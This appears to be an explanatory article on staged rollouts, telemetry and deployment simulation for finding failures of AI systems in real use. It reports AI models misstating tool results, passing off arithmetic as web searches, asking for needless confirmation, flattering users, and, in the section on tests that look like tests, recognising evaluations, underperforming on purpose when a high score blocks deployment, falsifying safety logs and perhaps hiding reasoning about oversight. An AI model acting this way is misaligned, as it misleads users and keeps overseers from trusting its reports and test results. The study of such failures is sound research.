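# Staged deployment and telemetry for finding failures of AI systems in use

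## What staged deployment and telemetry are

Staged deployment means releasing a new version of a system to successively larger groups of users and deciding before each expansion whether to proceed. Each stage has a defined group of users, a duration, and criteria the new version must meet before the developer widens access. Developers base these decisions largely on telemetry, the records a running system sends them about its behaviour and operating conditions. Makers of browsers, office software and cloud services worked this way before ChatGPT existed, and developers of AI assistants now use much the same methods.

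Staged deployment is useful because testing misses some defects. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who run large online services, explains that a test environment never matches the live service exactly and no set of tests covers every situation. In Google's experience, new software and new settings trigger most incidents. Staging limits how many people encounter a defect, though it does not remove the defect. If a new version fails one request in five and handles 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail until the developer reacts, compared with 20% if everyone gets the new version at once.

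The developer hopes to catch deployment-time failures, which are unwanted behaviours that appear when people use the system under real conditions. These failures may come from the model or from the software and hardware around it.

### From the developer's tests to every user

A new version first goes through pre-release evaluation, meaning any test done before real users depend on its output. For an AI model, this usually means running it on a set of tasks and having a grader, either a program or a model, label whether each output shows a given failure. A grader for a coding task can run the code, while a grader for tone is more likely to be a second model with written instructions. The model being tested normally runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, memory, tools and settings. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats a test of an agent as a test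 of the harness and model together, so a new version may be the old model with one line of its instructions changed.

Some methods test a new version on real inputs before anyone relies on its output. In shadow running, the developer feeds live inputs to the new version while users see only the old version's output. Google calls this traffic teeing and warns that the two versions can interfere with each other if they share stored data. In a deployment simulation, the developer gives a candidate model the openings of past real conversations and measures its replies.

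The developer's own staff come next. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) describes how Microsoft sorts users into "rings". The innermost ring holds at most several hundred people, who build the product or volunteered to try it, and the next holds hundreds to thousands of employees who use it in their ordinary work. Telemetry from groups of this size is enough for basic checks, such as whether the new feature switches on, whether anyone uses it and whether crashes have jumped. Microsoft's teams look for a worsening of roughly 10% or more in crash rates and similar measures, because much smaller changes can't be detected reliably with so few users.

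Outsiders usually join through opt-in testing, a stage in which volunteers use an unfinished version. The Windows Insider programme had over a million volunteers when Xia and colleagues wrote their paper. Volunteers send telemetry and written comments, which are often precise, but they represent other users poorly.

A canary is a small, usually random share of users or servers that gets the new version first, so that the developer can compare it with the rest. The fairest comparison is with a control group of similar users who keep the old version during the same period. People use software differently at weekends and on holidays, so comparing this week with last week mixes those differences with the effect of the new version. Each record also has to include the version that produced it, so that the developer can chart failures by version. For example, if 20% of requests fail in a 5% canary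 and almost none fail elsewhere, a chart of the whole service shows about 1% failing, which might be noise, while a chart split by version shows the 20%.

Confusingly, Google also gives the name Canary to a public edition of its Chrome browser that changes daily and gets minimal testing. People choose to install it, so in the terms used here it is opt-in testing. Chrome's engineers can begin the rollout of each update with 1–5% of users, and that group is closer to a canary in the sense used here.

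Much of the telemetry at this point comes from the client, the program or device on the user's side, such as an app, a command-line tool or a car. If the user's settings allow it, Chrome can report memory use, page-loading times and how often people use a feature. An AI product also needs signals about its answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the signals for ChatGPT include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

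If the canary looks sound, the developer enlarges the group in stages until it includes everyone. A soak period is the time a stage stays at a fixed size so that slow failures can appear. Microsoft calls it "bake time", and its *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* advises hours and days rather than minutes, so that people in other regions, or with other tasks, have time to use the new version normally. If the records look bad at any stage, the developer can order a rollback, which returns users to the previous version.

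Few products go through all of these steps. In May 2025, OpenAI described testing ChatGPT model updates with evaluations, hands-on trials by staff and safety tests, then running an A/B test with a small number of users before releasing them to everyone. An A/B test compares two versions by giving them to different users. OpenAI planned to add an opt-in "alpha" stage but had not yet done so. One update that April took two days to roll out, and the full rollback, a few days later, took about 24 hours.

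### Where the practice came from

The name "canary" comes from the birds that miners took underground, which succumbed to gas sooner than people did. Software companies released new builds to successive groups of users, called rings, and watched for trouble. Separately, they ran A/B tests to measure the effect of a single feature. Xia and colleagues describe how Microsoft combined the two practices by giving every ring its own control group, which made smaller changes detectable. Tracking a measure such as crash rate over time reliably detects only large changes, of perhaps 10%, whereas comparing randomly assigned groups with enough users can often detect changes below 1%.

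Cloud providers applied the same idea to whole data centres. Del Amo Casado's *Advancing safe deployment practices* describes the stages that all code and configuration updates pass through at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Updates start in canary regions, where Microsoft tries to reproduce the usage patterns of its public regions and sometimes injects faults. They then move to a pilot phase in production. Zhang, a programme manager at Azure, says the wait between phases lets engineers detect, at small scale, most of the regressions that testing missed.

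In 2019 OpenAI used the phrase "staged release" in a rather different sense, for publishing increasingly large versions of a model, each of which anyone could download on the day it appeared. The model, GPT-2, was a language model that could write passable news articles, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for propaganda and spam. In February it published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). According to OpenAI, versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) says the intervals gave time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers saw the approach as a smart precaution and others as a publicity stunt.

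In a survey by Cornell, one of OpenAI's outside partners, readers rated the credibility of the full GPT-2 model's text 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to go ahead with the release. At the last stage, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but conceded that it could not be aware of all threats. That finding is weak because people who downloaded GPT-2 ran it on their own machines, which sent OpenAI no telemetry.

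Today's assistants mostly run on the developer's servers, which makes telemetry and rollback possible again, and their releases look more like a browser's than like GPT-2's. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026), a survey of how companies build software around AI, lists shadow running, canaries and A/B tests as the usual sequence for new models and prompts. Adoption is uneven, though. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make its coding assistant less intelligent, but only in April 2026, after three separate changes had made the assistant worse.

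### Faults, preferences and misuse

Developers release systems in stages to find faults, to measure whether users prefer the new version, or to keep a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it. Each purpose needs a different group of users and different evidence, so a release that works well for one may not help with the others.

Finding faults requires starting with a small group, so that few people are harmed, and reacting quickly, while measuring preference requires a large and even comparison. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) makes this distinction for LinkedIn, where staff ran over 5,000 experiments a year. According to the paper, the small early steps exist to limit damage. Measurement should happen when half the users have the new version and half the old, since an even split is the most precise, and that step should last at least a week. LinkedIn's staff had been confusing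 the two purposes. They spent about 6 days on a 5% step and 6.5 days on a 50% step, and a common mistake was to prolong the small step in the hope of a statistically significant result.

Xu and colleagues advise moving on from a small rollout step as soon as the risk looks small. This is good advice for faults that show up quickly in the averages. A fault that takes time to develop, or that affects very few users, can go unnoticed if the step is short.

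A change can also disappoint users even when nothing is broken. In 2017 Microsoft tested a new default view in Word for Android that gave the document more of the screen and made editing easier. Most of the volunteers who commented said they liked it. But telemetry showed that engagement rose only among people who had created or edited a document, about 30% of the group, and fell among those who only opened and read one. Switches away from the default view within five seconds of opening a document rose by 13%. The Word team redesigned the feature.

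In April 2025, OpenAI launched a ChatGPT update because users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The model turned out to flatter people, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI had treated users' preference for the model as evidence that it had no faults, even though people tend to enjoy this kind of fault.

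To keep a capability from people who would misuse it, a developer has to choose who gets access. A canary release to a random 1% of users doesn't help, because that group should contain would-be misusers in about the same proportion as the other 99%. Complaint rates don't help either, since a person who gets good help with a phishing campaign has no reason to complain. The developer needs vetted recipients and outside specialists, and has to search actively for misuse. Rollback is also limited, because a company can cut off access to a model on its own servers but cannot recall one that people have downloaded.

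### When nothing crashes

A web server that fails to answer a request returns an error code, which a counter records, but a language model's wrong or evasive answer arrives with the same success code as a good one. Burns (2025) says in *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a talk about building Microsoft's Azure Copilot, that AI releases rarely give a clean "working" or "broken" signal. Any change to a model or its prompt may improve some responses and worsen others, so the developer has to judge the overall effect across many different inputs.

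Crash counts still matter for the harness and the servers, but to judge the answers the developer must add graders, ratings and complaints. Anthropic's guide to evaluations notes that live monitoring has no correct answer to grade against, and that user feedback is sparse, comes only from the few users who choose to give it, and leans towards severe problems. A version can also be better on average while it fails badly in one slice. A slice is a subset of users, requests or environments that share stated attributes, such as one type of device.

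One of the three Claude Code faults was of this kind. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change to make it cheaper for users to resume a session after more than an hour's idleness. The software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when the session resumed, but a bug made it do so on every later turn as well. The assistant kept working, but with less and less record of why it had taken its earlier actions, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The early complaints about Claude Code were hard to tell from the ordinary variation in feedback. Anthropic fixed this bug on 10 April.

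In a hypothetical case, a company releases a new version of its coding assistant to a canary group and keeps a control group of equal size on the old version. The new version works normally for almost everyone, failing only for people who resume a session after an idle hour. These failures don't cause crashes, so the company learns of them through complaints.

| Quantity in the invented example | Value |
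|---|---|
| Weekly users of the assistant | 2,000,000 |
| Canary, on the new version | 1% of users (20,000) |
| Control group, on the old version | 20,000 users |
| Share of users who complain in a normal week | 2% |
| Share of users who resume a session after an idle hour | 0.5% |
| Rise in the complaint rate of those users under the new version | 20 percentage points |

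## How real use differs from tests

The new version of the hypothetical coding assistant can pass all the developer's tests and still fail the 10,000 users a week who come back to an idle session, if every test session runs without a break. Real use also differs from tests in the requests people send, the length of sessions, what the system remembers, the harness and its tools, the servers and devices, and how users adapt to the system. Models can often recognise a test, so they might also behave differently during one.

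### The requests people send

Developers often choose test prompts because they are difficult or dangerous. Such prompts test how a model handles hard cases, but the results don't show how often users will meet a failure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) compared failure rates in ChatGPT with results on a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When OpenAI moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, replies that broke its rules on violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in real traffic, but the failure rate on the hard prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%.

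Williams and colleagues found 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Results on the hard prompts changed in the same direction in seven cases and in the opposite direction in three. In the other three, all about extremism, the results didn't change because the models passed every prompt.

Hard prompts can also exaggerate an improvement. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5 that raised the share of acceptable replies from 27% to 92% in over 1,000 difficult test conversations about mental health. That is an 89% drop in failures, but OpenAI estimated a 65% drop in similarly difficult conversations in real traffic. For suicide and self-harm, the drops were close, at 61% on the test and 65% in real traffic. The real-traffic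 estimates are uncertain because these conversations are so rare. Only about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Even a representative set of requests goes out of date, because holidays, news events and new features change what people ask. For a typical kind of failure, Williams and colleagues found more variation from week to week under a single model than between one model and its successor. Some of the weekly variation may come from changes OpenAI made during those weeks to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives.

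People also describe their problems less completely than test writers do. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the lab, but gave worse results than a Google search when volunteers used them, because of how the volunteers wrote their prompts. A person with a stomach ache may leave out the symptom that would settle the diagnosis, which someone writing a test question would know to include.

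### Long sessions and memory

A chat model normally receives the earlier conversation again with each new message. By the fiftieth turn, its input consists mostly of earlier questions and its own answers, so a test with one or two turns is weak evidence of how it will behave.

Microsoft ran into this in February 2023, a week after opening a limited preview of the chat feature in its Bing search engine. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into a tone its designers hadn't intended. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* reported that Bing had claimed to be sentient and had angrily ended chats when people questioned its answers. Microsoft suggested two causes: long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model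 tended to copy the user's tone.

The ratings gave little hint of this, since 71% of those on Bing's AI answers were thumbs up. Microsoft said in a second post that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, and cleared the conversation from the model's input at the end of each session. These limits kept users from having the long conversations that caused the trouble, but didn't make the model any better at handling them.

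OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described a more serious version of the problem. It acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its safeguards. A test that scores only the first reply would miss the later failure.

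OpenAI has since added long conversations to its tests. In October 2025 it claimed over 95% reliability on a set built from real situations and chosen because the model was likely to fail. Some dangers show up only when someone reads several conversations together. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives the example of a conversation with subtle signs of harmful intent, followed by another with a request that looks innocent by itself. In rare, high-risk cases, OpenAI now carries short safety notes from one conversation to the next. In its own tests with several conversations, safe responses improved by a relative 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others, but OpenAI did not publish the underlying failure rates.

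Ordinary memory features also carry information between conversations. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes how a memory system extracts short notes from a conversation, retrieves the relevant ones later and inserts them into the model's input. The paper finds that this may increase sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with real histories. Thirty-eight students at US colleges used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without each student's history, and used a grader to check whether the replies pointed out any wrongdoing by the person asking. When the models received a short profile drawn from the history, excessive agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro,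 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, so the effect is avoidable.

The sample was small, and all the histories came from conversations with GPT 4.1 Mini, even when the researchers tested other models. Still, most tests give a model no history. Jain and colleagues note that even WildChat, a public collection of real conversations that researchers often use, averages only 2.5 turns per user.

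Agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, can work for much longer than a chat lasts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. It also reports that limited internal use of one long-running model exposed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI concludes that test runs should be as long as real ones.

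### The harness and its tools

The harness determines what a model can do, so a failure may appear only with a particular tool or setting. The 2026 faults in Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, came from changes to the product around the model. In ChatGPT, GPT-5.1 had a browser, which it sometimes used as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. A developer who tested GPT-5.1 without a browser could not have seen this failure.

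Tool results also change with the state of the outside world. Bing's early answers had trouble with live sports scores, a problem that testing on a fixed set of stored web pages would not have revealed. Agents depend far more on outside conditions. According to Williams and colleagues, a typical agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, code and network services. In real use, a connection may drop or a colleague may have just changed the code, whereas in a clean test environment every service responds and every file is where the task's author put it. This difference matters for safety because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.

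A developer can rarely rebuild all of that state for a test, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the very harm the test is meant to prevent. One alternative is to have a second language model invent the tools' replies. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 runs by OpenAI staff of Codex, the company's coding agent. They showed another model pairs of runs, one real and one with invented replies, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the invented run only 11.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The figure reached 49.5% once the model inventing the replies could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only network services. So a realistic test of an agent needs much the same records and systems as the real work.

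### The servers that run the model

Whoever runs a language model chooses the processors, the numerical precision of the calculations and the settings for picking each word from the model's probabilities. Lower precision saves memory but slightly changes those probabilities. If two words are almost tied, a slight change can decide which one the model produces, and the rest of the answer depends on that word. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so different hosting companies may run the same model with different settings. A model tested at one host may therefore behave differently at another.

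Williams and colleagues measured how much a model's surroundings can matter. Before looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved in use, they forecast its failure rates by having it answer real conversations through software that differed from ChatGPT's. They predicted it would misuse the browser as a calculator 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find out why, they repeated the exercise with conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. Both the model and the kind of conversation matched, so any remaining gap had to come from the surrounding software. Most of their largest errors remained. They calculate that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold if the surrounding software had matched perfectly. For the failures they forecast worst, differences in the software therefore mattered more than differences in what people asked.

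They suspect the main cause was the software that sampled the model's replies, which they have since corrected. Imperfect copies of the tools may also have contributed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of serving. But serving problems alone can degrade a model's answers. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's systems degraded some of Claude's answers.

### Phones and clinics

When a model takes photographs as input, its output can depend on the device that took them. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, mounted five phones in front of a screen in a dark room and had them photograph the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks. They then ran the same image-recognition model on all the photographs. Its accuracy was similar for every phone, between 59% and 64%, but for 14–17% of the pictures, the model was right with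 at least one phone's photograph and wrong with another's.

Average accuracy didn't reveal the disagreement because different phones caused errors on different pictures. If one phone leads the model to miss a bottle and another leads it to miss a purse, their averages stay equal. The researchers traced much of the disagreement to the way phones process and compress images. Converting the same raw photographs with two different programs changed whether the model was right in 14% of cases, and saving them in different file formats did so in almost 10%. They found no evidence that the phones' processors or operating systems were a significant cause. To detect this kind of disagreement, a developer would need to run matching inputs through each device rather than compare only average accuracy.

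Google had a similar problem when it took an eye-screening model to clinics in Thailand. The model checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics and found that the model needed better photographs than the clinics could easily take. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the model was over 90% accurate in the lab but rejected more than a fifth of the images in the clinics. Google had designed it to reject poor images, and nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients whose images the model rejected had to visit a specialist on another day. Slow internet connections delayed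 the other images, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested a model on 29,943 photographs from Thailand. The human grader, the model or both judged 4,595 of them, about 15%, unreadable. The researchers calculated accuracy on the rest, where the model found 96.8% of the cases that were moderate or worse. That score measures how well the model reads usable photographs, but clinics also need to know how many patients will leave without a result, which the score could not have predicted.

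Later studies suggest that the model reads photographs accurately outside the lab. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites, where the model detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the same images. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 patients from more than 600,000 and found that the model detected 97.0% of severe cases. Lab tests had estimated the model's accuracy roughly correctly but had not revealed the problems with lighting, queues and internet connections.

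### Users who adapt

People change how they use a system as they get used to it, while test prompts stay the same. The Thai nurses retook or edited photographs that the model had rejected, which took time and changed the images it received. Bing's users began chatting with the search engine for fun, a use Microsoft admitted it hadn't fully envisioned, and a few kept going for two hours. Microsoft then limited chats to five turns, which changed users' behaviour again, so the first week's records were no longer a good guide to later weeks.

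Some harms are changes in the users themselves. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Such an attachment may develop over weeks of use, and it cannot develop in a scripted user that sends the same messages regardless of the model's replies.

It is less clear how much adaptation matters within a single conversation. In a deployment simulation, the candidate model usually writes only the next reply, so users never respond to it. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts, so adaptation within a conversation may matter little for the average rate of the failures they track. Their experiments don't show what happens over months, as people find new uses for a model or come to rely on it.

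### Tests that look like tests

A model can also tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave fresh copies of GPT-5.2 complete records of GPT-5.2 at work and asked whether each came from a conventional test or a real ChatGPT conversation. The copies labelled 98.9–100% of the test records as tests, depending on the test, and 5.38% of the real conversations. They labelled 5.12% of conversations from a deployment simulation as tests, almost the same rate as for real ones.

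A separate monitor also read the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while working, to check whether it included thoughts about how someone might grade or oversee the model.

| Where the records came from | Detector labelled as a test | Model reasoned about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for scheming (covertly working against the developer) | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the scoring) | 100% | 76.03% |
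| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench, a private coding test | 99.51% | 16.91% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.93% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA, a private set of questions | 98.89% | 0.84% |
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |

The detector's figures show that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked to look for one, but not that it was thinking about being tested while it worked. On the AIME problems, the detector spotted the test nearly every time, but the model's reasoning touched on grading or oversight in only 1.46% of cases. The detector seems to have relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Real conversations that it mistook for tests often involved homework or people trying out the model's abilities.

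A model can also recognise a test without behaving differently in it. For example, it can recognise that a mathematics problem comes from a competition and still solve it as it would for a student. To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, a developer has to alter the signs of a test while keeping the task the same and then compare the results, which the detector experiment did not do.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI cite earlier experiments in which remarks by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, about being in an alignment test affected how often it misbehaved. They found that such remarks became more common during one part of o3's training, rising from 2% to 20.6% of samples in alignment tests, although that part included no such tests.

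The change doesn't always make a model look better. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared o3 late in that training with the version OpenAI released. In one test, the model learns that a high score will prevent its deployment, which gives it a reason to answer badly on purpose. In that test, reasoning about grading and oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In another, which tempts the model to falsify safety logs, such reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. A developer therefore can't tell whether a model's score is too good or too bad just from knowing that the model can recognise the test.

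This kind of reasoning appears to be rare in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies, and the model didn't show in any of those replies that it knew where it was running. But both research teams could count only the reasoning that the models wrote down. In the log-falsification test, o3 may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to leave its thoughts about oversight out of its written reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell which.

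## Replaying past traffic before release

In a deployment simulation, a candidate model answers messages from past conversations before release. Nobody receives the new replies, so bad ones do no harm. Models also seldom identify the conversations as tests. Williams and colleagues use the method to forecast how often each kind of failure will occur after release, then check the forecasts against the actual rates.

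### From old conversations to a forecast

A simulation starts with a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. For each message, the researchers keep only the conversation up to and including that message. This prefix may be a single question or a long exchange in which the current model wrote all the earlier replies. The candidate model then writes the next reply, in software that imitates the live product as closely as possible.

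An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers add any important ones to their list of known failures, write a grader for each (here, a set of instructions for a language model), and then freeze the graders. The forecast for each failure is the share of simulated replies that its grader flags, so 30 flags in 200,000 replies gives a forecast of 15 per 100,000.

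After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real replies from the new model. If they had made a grader stricter since the forecast, the failure would seem more common than predicted even if the model behaved exactly as forecast. But an unchanged grader can still be inaccurate. If it misses half of all cases, the forecast and the rate measured after release can agree perfectly and both be too low.

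Williams and colleagues tested the method on OpenAI's reasoning models GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. All came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouragement of delusions, and nine concern misalignment, such as inventing a tool's output.

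The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they improved the simulation software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before they first looked at the real rates. They therefore couldn't have fitted the April forecasts to the results, but OpenAI didn't have those forecasts when it decided to release the model.

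### More common or less common

Before a launch, a developer first wants to know whether each failure will become more or less common. OpenAI usually relies on its set of hard prompts for this, which covers nine kinds of forbidden content. Three model changes give 27 comparisons, and in 13 of them the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of those 13 cases, while the hard prompts did so in seven.

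Both methods failed on sexual content when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1. The simulated rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000 replies, while the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7.

The score of 12 to seven slightly exaggerates the difference. Three of the hard prompts' six failures are the extremism cases, in which the test gave no direction. Of the remaining ten large changes, the simulation got nine right and the hard prompts seven. Across all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, the count is 20 to 16. Only four of the 13 large changes came with GPT-5.4, the one model whose forecasts the researchers registered in advance. The simulation got all four right and the hard prompts two.

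A simulation can correctly show whether a failure rate will rise or fall even when its estimates of the rate are wrong. For harassment, the simulated rate fell from 34.2 to 29.2 per 100,000 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and the real rate fell from 70.4 to 56.0. The comparison held because the simulation underestimated the rate by a similar proportion for both models, at about half the real rate.

### How close the rates came

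According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some failures are hundreds of times as common as others and remain so from one model to the next. A developer who assumed that nothing would change could also get a high correlation.

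Williams and colleagues therefore compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with exactly that assumption. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the results they later saw. If the forecast rate is *p* and the grader flags *K* of *N* real replies, the penalty is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

The penalty is smallest when *p* equals *K*/*N*, the rate that the grader found. The researchers averaged it over the 20 kinds of failure. The simulation had a lower penalty than the previous model's rate for 11 of them, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The registered test gave a p-value of 0.66, which is no evidence that the simulation forecasts better overall.

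A few common failures account for most of this average, because the same percentage error adds more to it when the failure is frequent. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
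| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results was very useful, because someone who assumed no change would have expected 65 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was more than three times that. But the forecast for false statements of fact was so low that it cancelled that entire gain.

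The simulation predicted the new model's rate better than the previous model's rate did for eight of the 11 failures whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times, and for three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues suggest that the old rate was hard to beat because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many respects, and that a fixed bias in their software mattered most where little else changed. But before a release, nobody knows which rates will change. The developer can start from the previous model's rate and treat a large simulated change as a reason to investigate, but shouldn't automatically replace the old rate with the simulated one.

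### Why p = 0.047 doesn't settle it

The researchers also tested whether the simulation forecasts GPT-5.4's rates better than the hard prompts do. Hard prompts don't directly measure the rate in real use, so for each kind of forbidden content, the researchers fitted a line relating three earlier models' test results to their real rates, and used it to estimate GPT-5.4's rate. Each line had only three points, and some estimates were poor. GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, which led to an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation's forecast was 12.0.

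The simulation came closer for six of the nine kinds of content. The researchers used a sign-flip test to check whether luck could explain this. If the two methods were equally good, each of the nine differences in penalty would be equally likely to favour either method. There are 512 possible combinations of signs, and 24 of them favour the simulation at least as strongly as the real result. This gives p = 24/512 = 0.047, just under the customary limit of 0.05.

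A test is confirmatory only if the researchers settle the forecasts and the analysis before they see the results. Williams and colleagues found a programming error in the hard-prompt estimates after looking at GPT-5.4's real rates. Before the correction, the simulation won eight of nine comparisons, with p = 0.006. The correction made their method look worse, so there is little reason to suspect them of choosing a convenient answer. Still, people who know the results may search harder for some mistakes than for others, and a p-value doesn't account for that. Williams and colleagues say the result isn't confirmatory.

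The forecasts from 6 March, the only ones made before the release, did better in seven of nine comparisons (p = 0.13). The simulation probably forecasts rates better than the hard prompts do, but establishing this would require another release, with the software and the analysis fixed beforehand.

### Calculator hacking

The researchers know of only one significant new kind of misalignment that appeared in ChatGPT during these releases. GPT-5.1 would do arithmetic in its browser and present it as a web search, a behavior OpenAI calls calculator hacking.

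When the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release, their audit revealed the behaviour, which means OpenAI could have known about it before any user did. GPT-5.1 produced the failure in response to ordinary requests that people had sent to GPT-5, so nobody had to think of it and write a test for it.

The discovery of calculator hacking is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight. An audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. If the audit reliably notices anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and there were at most ten new kinds to find, it is unlikely that any new kind occurs in more than about 2.9 per 100,000 replies. The single success with calculator hacking is weak evidence that the audit is that reliable.

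The simulation predicted that the rate of calculator hacking would fall steeply from GPT-5.2's level, but it tripled. A developer who trusted the forecast would have thought the problem nearly solved. A replay can reveal a failure and still misestimate how often it will occur.

### Replay errors and traffic errors

A forecast can be wrong because the replay software differs from the live product or because the traffic has changed. By running GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's, Williams and colleagues could split the error into two ratios:

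forecast ÷ real rate = (rate on old traffic ÷ rate on own traffic) × (rate on own traffic ÷ real rate)

Both rates in the first pair of brackets come from the same replay software, so that ratio shows the effect of changed traffic. In the second pair, the model and the traffic are the same and only the software differs. The two errors can cancel, so a forecast looks perfect if changed traffic doubles it and faulty software halves it.

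The worst errors came mostly from the software. OpenAI considers this good news because engineers can copy a live product more closely but can't control what people will ask. This finding holds for one GPT-5 model following another, but a model with a new tool, or one much more capable than its predecessor, could attract requests that hardly appear in the old records.

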